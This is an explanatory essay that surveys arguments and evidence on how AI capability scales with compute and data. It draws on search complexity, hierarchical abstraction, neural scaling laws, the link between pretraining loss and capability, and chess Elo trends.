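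Suppose one program for x is 20 bits long and runs for about a billion steps, or 2³⁰. Its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time is 50. Another program is 35 bits long but finishes in 1,024 steps, or 2¹⁰, for a total of 45. If no other program has a lower total, Kt(x) is 45. Adding one bit to a program's length raises the total as much as doubling its running time.

This relationship comes from Levin search, which takes roughly 2^l × t steps. The base-2 logarithm of that number is l + log₂ t, the quantity used to define Kt, so it follows from the definition alone that a searcher with C steps can solve problems with a Kt of up to about log₂ C. If we measured difficulty in steps instead of bits, the same searcher's ability would be proportional to its compute.

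The AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo uses this approach to measure the difficulty of tasks. Roughly, a task is as difficult as its easiest adequate solution, counting the length of the solution and the logarithm of the computation it needs. The method can put letter-series puzzles from an intelligence test and problems for a machine on one scale, without reference to how well people do. It also rates perfect chess as hard, whereas a measure based on program length alone would not. These advantages don't depend on the logarithm, because a scale in steps would rank the tasks in the same order.

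In a comment on *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, one reader defines intelligence as finding short programs and compares ordinary AI training to mining cryptocurrency. In both, people design an algorithm and hardware, then use them to run a search. If the search space covered grows exponentially over time, the length of the programs that can be found grows linearly. The commenter expects faster growth once AI can also improve the search method. The first half of this argument treats training as close to brute force, so its estimate is pessimistic in the same way as one based on Levin search.

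Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of AI, proposed the other measure, which scores optimisation power by how rare a result is. One ranks all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, finds the fraction at least as good as the one it achieved, and takes minus the base-2 logarithm of that fraction. An outcome in the best thousandth scores about 10 bits, and one in the best millionth scores about 20. An agent that picks outcomes at random and keeps the best needs about 1,000 tries to score 10 bits and a million to score 20, so its optimisation power grows with the logarithm of the number of tries.

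Better searchers do not have to follow that curve. Consider a lock with 30 two-position switches and only one setting that opens it. Opening the lock scores 30 bits. Someone trying settings blindly may need a billion attempts. If each switch clicks when it is in the right position, about 30 attempts are enough, and a lock with 300 switches takes about 300. Each attempt adds about one bit, so optimisation power grows linearly with effort. The measure uses a logarithm to convert rarity into bits, but the number of operations needed per bit depends on the structure of the problem.

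Rarity can also be a poor guide to value. The measure uses only the order of the agent's preferences, so an outcome in the best billionth scores 10 bits more than one in the best millionth, even if the agent barely prefers it. Two agents can also reach equally rare outcomes with very different amounts of compute. Some people would divide the bits by the resources used, so that the more efficient agent scores higher. On that definition, giving a blind search more compute makes it *less* intelligent, because a million tries yield 20 bits and a billion yield only 30.

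### Worst cases and useful answers

Gwern's main reply to the search argument is that complexity theory usually describes the worst case of an exact and fully general problem, which people rarely need to solve. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list. A textbook method that guarantees the shortest route takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities. If it took as many steps as there were operations in GPT-4's training, it could solve the problem for about 71 cities. But people have found exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities, because programs can exploit regularities in real maps. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, researchers had found a route within 0.0474% of the optimum by 2007.

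Programs can also avoid a worst case by making random choices and accepting a tiny chance of error, or by specialising in the inputs they encounter. People can change the problem too. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow lines painted on the floor. Logical satisfiability problems, which involve determining whether some assignment of true and false makes a long formula true, are very hard in the worst case. But Gwern cites a planning program that solved one with almost 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds, excluding the time taken to set up the formula.

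Gwern is less convincing on speed. Better code and specialised chips can make one agent many times faster than another, and Gwern argues that this lets the faster agent handle inputs several times larger. That is true when running time grows like n or n³, where n is the number of items in the input. When it grows like 2ⁿ, a thousandfold speed-up lets the agent handle about ten more items, whether it could already handle 20 or 2,000.

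Approximation still has diminishing returns. Closing the last fraction of a percentage point between a route and the shortest possible one can take an enormous amount of computation, and no improvement is possible beyond that. But tiny improvements can matter a great deal in a competition. Gwern points out that shipping companies make profits of only a few per cent of revenue, so removing the last 1% or 2% of inefficiency from its planning would give one of them a major advantage over its rivals. Its profit may rise sharply even though its routes get only slightly shorter.

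Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Complexity*, tested whether language models use more compute on problems with longer worst-case running times. They gave five models without access to tools 12 classic problems, with lists of 10 to 100 items. As a rough measure of inference compute, they counted the tokens (pieces of words) that the models wrote while working. For each model, they compared the ranking of problems by average token count with the ranking by worst-case running time. The correlations were between 0.008 and 0.213, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

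With 80 items, one of the larger models needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy at sorting than at subset sum, the problem of finding a group of numbers that add up to a target. This looks especially odd from the viewpoint of complexity theory, because sorting takes only about n log n steps, whereas the number of possible groups doubles with every item. Wu and colleagues suggest that errors build up in a sorted list because it is a long answer, while a model can often spot a promising group without an exhaustive search.

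The experiment is good evidence that worst-case theory does not predict which tasks take language models the most tokens. It is weaker evidence about how token use grows with list size, because the token counts are averages over all the list sizes and the programs that generated the lists did not search for worst cases. On the more difficult tasks, difficulty did rise with the length of the list. Wu and colleagues' difficulty score averages a model's accuracy over the logarithm of its token budget. They chose the logarithm so that the largest budgets would not dominate the score, which is sensible, but it assumes that going from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 matters as much as going from 8,000 to 16,000.

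### Stored solutions

The search argument also treats each problem as if the agent had never solved one before. In practice, people and programs remember what they find, and a stored solution can save an exponential amount of later search.

Suppose an agent needs a 40-bit program, which takes about a trillion tries to find by brute force. The agent then saves the program in a library of 1,024 routines, where it can call it up with a 10-bit index. If a later problem requires the same program plus 10 bits of new code, the agent has to find only 20 bits, which takes about a million tries. Searching through 50-bit programs without the library would take about 10¹⁵ tries, a billion times as many.

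The first search still took a trillion tries, and the routine it found saves compute only if it is useful again. A larger library also makes each search longer. Each time the library doubles, the index numbers get one bit longer, so a search for the right combination of five routines takes 32 times as long. An agent whose problems have nothing in common gains nothing from a library and stays on the logarithmic curve. But if the same parts keep coming back, early compute makes later compute more productive, and the size of the problems the agent can solve may grow much faster than the logarithm of its total compute.

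### Layers of abstraction

A routine that stands for 40 bits of code is a simple abstraction, and routines can be parts of larger routines. The abstraction argument extends this to many levels. If each item at one level summarises b items at the level below, an item at level n covers bⁿ cases at the bottom. With b equal to 10, an item at level three covers a thousand cases and an item at level six covers a million. If an agent needs memory and processing for every case it covers, the depth n grows with the logarithm of both. Proponents suggest depth as the natural unit of intelligence because deeper abstractions seem to separate a scientist's understanding from a list of observations.

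*Outline for a Theory of Intelligence* (Albus, 1991) draws on robot control systems to describe a layered design with much the same proportions. At each higher level, plans extend about ten times further in space and time, and details get about ten times coarser. Seven levels span the range from three milliseconds to one day, a ratio of about 29 million, or roughly twelvefold per level. Albus defined intelligence as the ability to act appropriately in an uncertain environment, and did not measure it by the number of levels. He thought its degree depended on computing power, the quality of the algorithms, and the information and values the system had stored.

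Albus had two reasons for the layers. Control systems nested inside one another tend to become unstable unless they run at very different speeds. And the computation needed to make a plan grows exponentially with the number of steps, so he limited each planner to around ten steps and left anything further ahead to the level above.

The second reason, layered abstraction, counts against the logarithm. With two options at every step, a 1,000-step plan has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ versions, about 10³⁰¹, which is more than any computer could compare. Three levels of planners can cover the same 1,000 steps if each planner looks ten steps ahead and each step at one level stands for ten at the level below. Each planner then compares 1,024 plans. If the agent works out only the first task at each level in detail, as in Albus's illustration, it compares 3,072 plans in total and still has a rough plan for all 1,000 steps.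 A fourth level adds 1,024 comparisons and extends the horizon to 10,000 steps. The number of levels therefore grows linearly with compute, and the horizon grows exponentially.

This calculation assumes that a planner can judge a high-level option without checking the details, which is often false. A plan to drive to the airport fails if the car won't start. The calculation also takes the levels as given, although someone or something first had to learn which summaries are reliable. Still, it shows that covering a thousand cases need not take a thousand times as much computation as covering one, and the abstraction argument depends on this.

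### A tree that reuses its parts

The same problem affects the claim about memory. In a binary tree where every item above the bottom has two parts, a depth of n gives 2ⁿ items at the bottom and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 in total. Writing out every item in a tree of depth 40 takes about 2.2 trillion entries. If the tree is stored this way, each extra level doubles the memory required, so depth is logarithmic in memory.

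But suppose the tree represents a piece of music that repeats a single bar. The first level is the bar played twice, the second is the first level played twice, and so on. Forty levels and the original bar describe more than a trillion bars in 41 entries. Each further level takes one more entry, so depth grows linearly with memory.

Repeating one bar is an extreme case, but more varied pieces can work the same way. A composer might have 200 different phrases at each level, each made from two phrases at the level below. Each level then adds 200 entries, however long the piece becomes. A tree with no pattern is the opposite extreme. If each of the 2ⁿ items at the bottom is a 0 or a 1, there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible trees, and most of them need about 2ⁿ bits under any method of storage. The logarithm is therefore right for patternless data, but this is a problem for the argument because abstraction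 is least useful there. A summary of random details gives very little information about them.

Processing does not always grow in proportion to memory. A program can find the billionth bar by going down the tree from the top, which takes 40 steps. Playing the whole piece takes more than a trillion steps, even though the instructions fit on a page. So the depth of this one structure is linear in the memory that stores it and logarithmic in the compute needed to play it.

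### How much data a hierarchy takes to learn

Unlike the composer, a learner has to discover which phrases to reuse. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini et al., 2023) studies how many examples this takes, using an artificial language called the Random Hierarchy Model. A program generates each string by replacing a class label with s symbols, then replacing each of those with s more, and so on for L rounds, which produces sᴸ symbols. Every label or symbol has m alternative expansions, which the program picks at random when it sets up the language. These alternatives are synonyms, because swapping one for another never changes the label. No two symbols share an expansion. The learner sees only finished strings and their labels, and must predict the labels of new strings.

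Deep networks needed about n × mᴸ examples, where n is the number of labels, to cut their error to a tenth of what guessing would give. Each extra level therefore multiplied the number of examples needed by m, so the depth a network could learn grew with the logarithm of the number of examples. A network can recognise synonyms because they occur with the same labels equally often, but each level between the symbols and the label mixes m alternatives and weakens that signal, so the network needs m times as many examples to detect it.

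Cagnetta and colleagues present this as good news, because the strings get exponentially longer with depth. If s is 2 and m is 10, learning strings twice as long takes ten times as many examples. The data required therefore grows as a power of string length, whereas shallow networks in their experiments had to be trained on a large fraction of all possible strings. As the amount of data increases, the depth that can be learned grows logarithmically and the string length grows as a power law.

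Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, proved that under mild conditions, about mᴸ examples are enough for a deep network trained one layer at a time. The conjectured number for shallow networks is m^(sᴸ). With s = 2, m = 10 and L = 4, that is about 10,000 examples for the deep network and 10¹⁶ for a shallow one. The proof uses a network whose layout matches the tree, and it doesn't rule out a learner that needs far fewer examples.

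Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, found such a learner. Language models usually learn by predicting missing symbols. In this language, that takes about v × mᴸ⁺¹ examples, where v is the number of symbols at each level, because higher levels are ever more weakly connected to individual symbols at the bottom. Their learner instead predicts its own internal representations. Once it has grouped the synonyms at one level, it treats the groups as symbols and looks for synonyms among them. Each level is then no harder to learn than the first, so the whole hierarchy below the label takes about v × m³ examples at any depth, apart from logarithmic factors. About v × m further labelled examples are enough to learn the labels.

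The table compares the methods for a language with 20 labels, 20 symbols at each level, 10 expansions for each and two symbols per expansion. It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Depth | Length of a string | Rules in the language | Examples, learning from labels | Examples, predicting missing symbols | Examples, predicting own representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 400 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
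| 4 | 16 | 800 | 200,000 | 2 million | 20,000 |
| 8 | 256 | 1,600 | 2 billion | 20 billion | 20,000 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 3,200 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 20,000 |

Korchinski and colleagues proved their result for a clustering algorithm, assuming that the random rules are reasonably balanced and that different symbols can be told apart by their contexts. They then trained a stack of small neural networks on the same principle, and the number of examples it needed did not change between depths of 3 and 7. They also tested data2vec, an existing method in which a network sees a string with gaps and predicts the representations that a slowly updated copy of itself forms from the full string. At a depth of 4, the number of examples it needed grew roughly as m^2.8, close to the predicted m^3. Networks of the same size that predicted missing symbols followed the much steeper rule.

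The number of rules grows by 200 a level, so the memory needed to store the language is linear in depth, as in the tree with reuse. Compute grows faster because each example still has 2ᴸ symbols. If the compute needed for learning is proportional to the number of symbols read, each extra level takes 20 times as much compute when the learner uses labels, but only twice as much when it predicts representations. A thousandfold increase in compute then adds about 2.3 levels with the first method and 10 with the second. Depth grows logarithmically with compute either way, although the slopes differ by a factor of more than four. The *length* of the strings that the second learner can handle, however, grows linearly with its compute.

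It is uncertain how far these results apply to real language. In the Random Hierarchy Model, every string has a tree of the same shape, no expansion is ambiguous, and no rule can refer to itself. Human languages break all three restrictions. Korchinski and colleagues suggest comparing data2vec with an otherwise identical network that predicts the next symbol, using increasing amounts of data. Until somebody does this, their result is best taken as a counterexample to the general claim that learning deeper abstractions must take exponentially more examples. It does not show that language models could avoid this exponential growth.

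### Is each level worth the same?

Even where depth grows logarithmically with compute, calling depth the natural scale of intelligence assumes that each level adds an equal amount of intelligence. Fechner made the same kind of assumption about just-noticeable differences in sensation, and it needs a defence in both cases.

In the Random Hierarchy Model, a level's value depends on the task. A learner that only has to predict labels gets little direct benefit from recognising synonyms at the bottom, and can answer reliably only once it has connected them all the way to the top. A learner that predicts missing symbols benefits most from the lower levels, because higher ones are more weakly connected to the symbols. Even when both have learned the same number of levels, the top level is decisive for predicting labels but makes almost no difference to predicting symbols.

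Albus's hierarchy has a similar problem. Extending a robot's plans from three hundredths of a second to three tenths might let it catch a falling cup, and extending them from a day to ten days might let it order spare parts before it runs out. Each extension adds one level, but which one is worth more depends on whether the robot works in a kitchen or a factory. The designer also has some freedom in where to divide the levels. Albus says that a designer could cover longer periods by adding levels or by increasing the ratio between them, so the same robot could have seven levels or five.

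In the discussion under *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, the post's author reaches a similar conclusion about levels of difficulty. He or she guesses that tasks are spread fairly smoothly over a wide range of difficulty, but thinks the value of solving them varies and is hard to predict. The first minds to reach a new level may find many easy gains, which become scarcer once others catch up. Solving one task can also make another much easier, so a task's level may change as knowledge accumulates. If so, equal steps in difficulty could bring very unequal steps in scientific or economic results, in either direction.

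A reply to *The curve of capability*, another LessWrong post, argues that between the chimpanzee and the human, natural selection quadrupled the brain's computing power and added a small percentage of complexity, and capability made a huge jump. Quadrupling is only two doublings, a modest distance on a logarithmic scale. The example can't show what compute alone contributed, because evolution changed the brain's organisation at the same time. But anyone who treats each doubling as an equal amount of intelligence has to explain why those two seem to have mattered so much more than earlier ones.

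## What do the scaling laws of neural networks show?

Researchers can train neural networks with different amounts of compute and measure the results, whereas the curves from the arguments about search and abstraction rest on assumptions about how an agent works. Researchers usually measure prediction loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. As compute grows, the loss falls towards a floor as a power law, so its curve is neither logarithmic nor linear.

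### How researchers find a scaling law

A language model reads text one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 1/2 gives 0.69 and a probability of 1/100 gives 4.6. Researchers average this loss over text that was not used in training, and the average is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. An average loss of 0.69 is the same as the loss from giving heads and tails equal probability on a fair coin toss.

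Researchers find a scaling law by training many networks of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then plot loss against compute with both axes on a logarithmic scale, where a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports that loss falls approximately as a power law with compute, data and the number of parameters. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord calculates what the paper's exponents imply. Loss was proportional to compute to the power −0.050, so doubling the compute reduced loss by only 3.4%. Halving the loss took 20 doublings, or about a million times the compute. The same halving took about 2,000 times the data or 8,000 times the parameters, when nothing else was in short supply.

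This law has no floor. Taken literally, it means that a model with enough compute could predict nearly every word of a novel it had never seen. But some of any text is unpredictable, so Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), at the AI laboratory DeepMind, included a floor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

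The formula for the loss is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text. A/N^α is the loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the loss from having too little data. Their sum is the reducible loss. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

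The separate terms let us work out which resource a model lacks. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. Its memory term is 0.05 and its data term is 0.25, so even an infinitely large network trained on the same text would have cut the loss by only 0.05. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla with about the same compute, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla's memory term is slightly higher, at 0.08, but its data term is only 0.16. Its predicted loss is therefore 1.94, compared with 1.99 for Gopher.

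### A million times or 90 times?

Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. Halving the parameter term of the loss takes 7.7 times the parameters, and halving the data term takes 11.9 times the tokens, so halving both takes about 90 times the compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure. If developers split compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the reducible loss falls with compute C as C^(−0.154), where 0.154 is αβ/(α + β). If they enlarge only the network, the data term stays the same and progress stalls.

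The figure of 90 needs a correction. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues recovered data points from a graph in the DeepMind paper and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. Their own fit has a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37, which means that halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute.

That is still far from a million, mainly because Kaplan and colleagues' figure is for halving the total loss, while Hoffmann and colleagues' is for halving only the part above the floor. For a model with a total loss of 2.00, of which 0.31 is reducible, the original DeepMind formula predicts that 90 times the compute would halve the 0.31 and bring the total down to about 1.85, a fall of 8%. Under that formula, no amount of compute could bring the total down to 1.00, whereas the 2020 law predicts that a million times the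 compute would.

The laws also disagree about losses well above the floor. Kaplan and colleagues' graph shows the total loss falling from 6 to 3 over a millionfold increase in compute. The DeepMind formula gives the same fall for an increase of about 2,300 times. The groups used different texts, so the floor may not be exactly the same for both. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes much of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Their count left out the table that turns tokens into numbers, which holds a large share of a small network's parameters.

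The DeepMind curve bends away from a straight line, which Ord took to mean that its scaling is even worse than a power law. This is true of the total loss, but a floor on the loss produces the same bend even when the reducible part follows a power law.

### The same law on three scales

The table shows what happens if the reducible loss R starts at 1 and falls as C^(−0.154) towards a floor of 1.69.

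| Compute | Reducible loss R | Total loss | −log₁₀ R | R^(−6.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.69 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 2.39 | 0.15 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 2.18 | 0.31 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 2.04 | 0.46 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12 | 1.81 | 0.92 | 1,000,000 |

Total loss levels off. Minus the logarithm of R rises by 0.154 with each tenfold increase, because taking logarithms of a power law turns it into a straight line:

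−log₁₀ R = 0.154 log₁₀ C + constant

On this scale, a language model improves logarithmically with compute, as Altman's rule requires. If the score is instead R raised to the power −6.5 (about −1/0.154), it is proportional to compute.

The only use for R^(−6.5) is to make the line straight. Fogelson and colleagues justify using −log R on the grounds that a model's error rate on a task is roughly proportional to its reducible loss when both are small. People often count reliability in "nines", so that going from 90% to 99% is one step and from 99% to 99.9% is another. Whether those steps are equally valuable depends on the consequences of an error. A firm that pays £100 for every mistake saves £900 per hundred tasks on the first step and £90 on the second, so it would do better to count errors directly. An engineer building a long chain of operations, in which one mistake ruins the whole result,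 has good reason to count nines.

Using −log R also requires knowing the floor, since R is what remains after subtracting it. In *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, Ignatov (2026) doubts that researchers can usually determine the floor by fitting a curve. He analysed 117 published curves, typically with 11 models each, that relate the error of AI systems to resources such as compute, parameters or energy. On the typical curve, the usual formula, a power law plus a floor, put the floor at 96% of the lowest error, which would mean the systems had almost no room left to improve.

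Ignatov then simulated curves that had no floor, with the same number of points over the same range. Fitting the formula to them still produced a floor, which ranged from 1% to 98% of the lowest error depending on the shape of the curve. A different formula with the same number of adjustable values predicted models left out of the fit just as well, with a typical error of 2.57%, compared with 2.60% for the original formula.

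There is strong evidence that loss falls smoothly over many orders of magnitude, but much weaker evidence about where it will stop. The two estimates of the floor for the DeepMind experiments, 1.69 and 1.82, differ by about half of Chinchilla's reducible loss, even though a fit to hundreds of language models should be more trustworthy than a fit to 11.

### Where the exponent might come from

Sharma and Kaplan (2022), whose theory Ignatov cites, treat each training example as a point in a d-dimensional space, where d is the number of independent ways the examples vary. They assume that a network with N parameters divides this space into about N regions. Halving the width of every region takes twice as many regions on a line, four times as many on a flat surface, and 4,096 times as many in 12 dimensions. If the network fits a straight line or plane in each region, its error there grows with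 the square of the region's width, and the loss grows with the square of the error. The loss then falls as N^(−4/d). An exponent of 0.34 would mean that text has about 12 such dimensions, and the 2020 exponent of about 1/13 would mean 52.

Other theories start from how often words or facts occur. Ignatov mentions Debowski (2026), who derives a law for loss from a law about vocabulary. In a simple model of the general idea, predicting text depends on a huge number of separate facts, and the k-th most common fact occurs with frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a). A network with room for only the N most common facts makes mistakes on the rest, whose combined frequency is proportional to N^(−a). This combined frequency is the same kind of sum as in the toy environments for universal intelligence.

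In the second model, the number of facts the network stores is proportional to its memory, so growth is linear when measured by the number of facts. The loss falls only as a power law because each new fact is rarer than the last and so reduces the average loss by less.

Both theories can produce almost any exponent if d or a is free to vary, so matching a known exponent is weak evidence for either. A better test would be to measure the dimension or the frequencies first and then predict the exponent from them.

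### Ord's scaling paradox

Ord argues that the scaling laws, which AI companies often present as a success, are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". He defines accuracy as the reciprocal of loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Under the 2020 law, the compute required then grows with the 20th power of the accuracy. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the computation it requires grows as a fixed power of its size, but the powers they have in mind are rarely above 3. Ord adds that the original graphs make the lines look steep by stretching a small range of losses to fill the same space as many orders of magnitude of compute.

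Ord does not conclude that the companies were foolish to spend the money. In 2020, a large firm could still afford to increase compute a thousandfold. The financial value of a model might also rise much faster than its accuracy. People learn to think without reading the entire internet, which means much more efficient methods must be possible.

The 20th power depends on measuring loss from zero. Measuring it from the DeepMind floor instead gives a power of about 6.5, or 5.6 after the correction. That is still steep, so the paradox remains for loss itself but is milder.

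The usual reply is that a small fall in loss can be a large gain in ability. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares prediction loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly. One reason is that loss is averaged over all tokens, most of which are routine. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token proof settles the key step. If a new model raises the probability of that token from 1% to 50% and predicts everything else as before, its average loss on the proof falls by only 0.004, but it now finds the key step in half of its attempts instead of one in a hundred.

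This example shows that the reply can be true, but not that it usually is, because slightly better guesses about commas could lower the average loss by just as much. Finding out which is more typical requires looking at what models could do at different losses.

### What models could do at each loss

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the most useful record of how loss relates to ability. It measures loss on a set of the company's own code. According to OpenAI, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning. A model at about 0.76 started to resolve open problems in mathematics. Loss fell 16% from 0.91 to 0.76, which is a 20% gain in accuracy by Ord's definition. A 20% gain seems a poor description of the difference between GPT-4 and a system that produces new mathematics.

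thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that almost everything about AI improves over time, so the record doesn't prove that lower loss caused the mathematical breakthroughs. There is good reason to take this seriously. Developers train a model in two stages, first on predicting text (pretraining) and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out, pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage at all. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study, is now chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic.

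*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, gives figures from Kaplan's post that show how much loss can fail to measure. The scores are from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points while loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-highest score. Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool, because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining. But for finished models, the reply to Ord is only partly right. Some large gains in ability came with small falls in loss because they came from a stage of training that loss doesn't measure, which also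 uses compute.

### The acceleration of 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to loss over time, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

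If effective compute multiplies by the same factor every year, a scaling law predicts that reducible loss will shrink by the same percentage each year, so each year's fall will be smaller than the last. A faster fall would require faster growth in effective compute or a change in the law.

Anyone who estimated the floor from the slow years before 2026 would also have set it too high. If effective compute grew twelvefold a year, as Epoch's estimates imply, and the DeepMind exponent held for OpenAI's code, reducible loss should have shrunk by about 32% a year. A fall of 0.022 would then mean that only about 0.07 of reducible loss was left, which would put the floor above 0.8. OpenAI has already reached a loss well below that, and expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

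thezvi reports that pretraining had made little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a LessWrong user, gives a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed for two years to carry out larger pretraining runs, while its researchers kept finding better methods. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI then had five or six months before GPT-6.2, enough for a large training run or several overlapping ones. gw does not insist that this is what happened, but thinks it is the explanation that others have to beat.

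OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. This explanation also fits the chip shortage that the publication Transformer described in 2025. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considered unrealistic.

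Some of the shape could be an artefact of measurement. According to thezvi, Ord has raised this possibility, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so such a change can raise a model's loss per token even if the model is no worse at predicting the text. That might hide some progress in the flat years, but it would not explain a steep fall two years later. Microsoft has reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on the same test set with the same tokens, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, so the low values are not unique to OpenAI's models.

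Two indices of capability show no matching break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model with lower loss might gain less than an older one from writing long chains of reasoning. If so, loss and the capabilities of finished models can start to improve faster at different times.

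### Added compute or better methods

OpenAI published the losses of its models but not the compute it used to train them. An outsider can estimate the increase in effective compute that would account for the fall from 0.91 to 0.76, but the estimate depends heavily on the unknown floor. With the DeepMind exponent, the increase is about 6-fold if the floor is 0.3, about 19-fold if it is 0.5 and about 270-fold if it is 0.65. Even if the floor were known, the calculation would not separate the effects of larger training runs from those of better methods.

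机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less. That is less than five times the estimate for GPT-4 (2023). With unchanged methods, five times the compute would cut reducible loss by only about 22%. Most of the improvement since GPT-4 must therefore have come from better algorithms, better data and better use of reinforcement learning, unless GPT-4 was unusually inefficient for its time.

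A separate METR review examined why Anthropic's progress had sped up. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the company was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out additional compute as the cause, and its best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The review relied on test scores, not loss, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. The review also covers only the speed-up, so compute could still account for a good part of the progress Anthropic was already making.

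The effects of compute and algorithms can't always be separated, because some methods work better at larger scales. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network handles each token. The method might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵, so a small experiment would show almost no benefit.

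A method like this both shifts the curve and changes its exponent, so it is an exception to Ord's claim that better algorithms don't change how AI scales. If the saving in Davidson's example grows smoothly between the two sizes, effective compute rises as C^1.11, and the exponent for reducible loss goes from 0.154 to 0.171. Halving the reducible loss then takes about 57 times the compute instead of 90. The curve is still a power law with steep diminishing returns, but over five orders of magnitude of compute, the larger exponent gives the same gain as nearly four times the compute.

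## How does playing strength in games grow with compute?

Prediction loss is hard to translate into ability, but in a game, ability is almost the same as winning. Most studies find that each tenfold increase in compute raises a program's Elo rating by a steady amount, usually between 200 and 500 points. Elo is a logarithm of Bradley–Terry strength, so these results also mean that strength grows as a power of compute, with an exponent that is sometimes close to 1.

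### Sixty years of chess programs

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares the ratings of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the number of positions each could examine, a measure of inference compute. Each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 242 Elo, compared with the 200 that IBM's Deep Blue team had assumed when planning its hardware. In Go, 104 observations since 1990 showed a gain of 246 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute. Compute accounted for 88% of the variation in the chess ratings and 49% in the Go ratings.

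Chess software also improved greatly over those decades. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8, a much later program, would still have played at about 3,000 Elo on a 1997 home computer. Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion that year, was a supercomputer. Later programs ran on more compute but were also better written, so some of the rise in a graph of rating against compute comes from software. Thompson and colleagues argue that engineers' experiments had already shown that compute improves performance. Those experiments are good evidence that compute helps, but they don't establish that compute alone produced a gain of 242 Elo.

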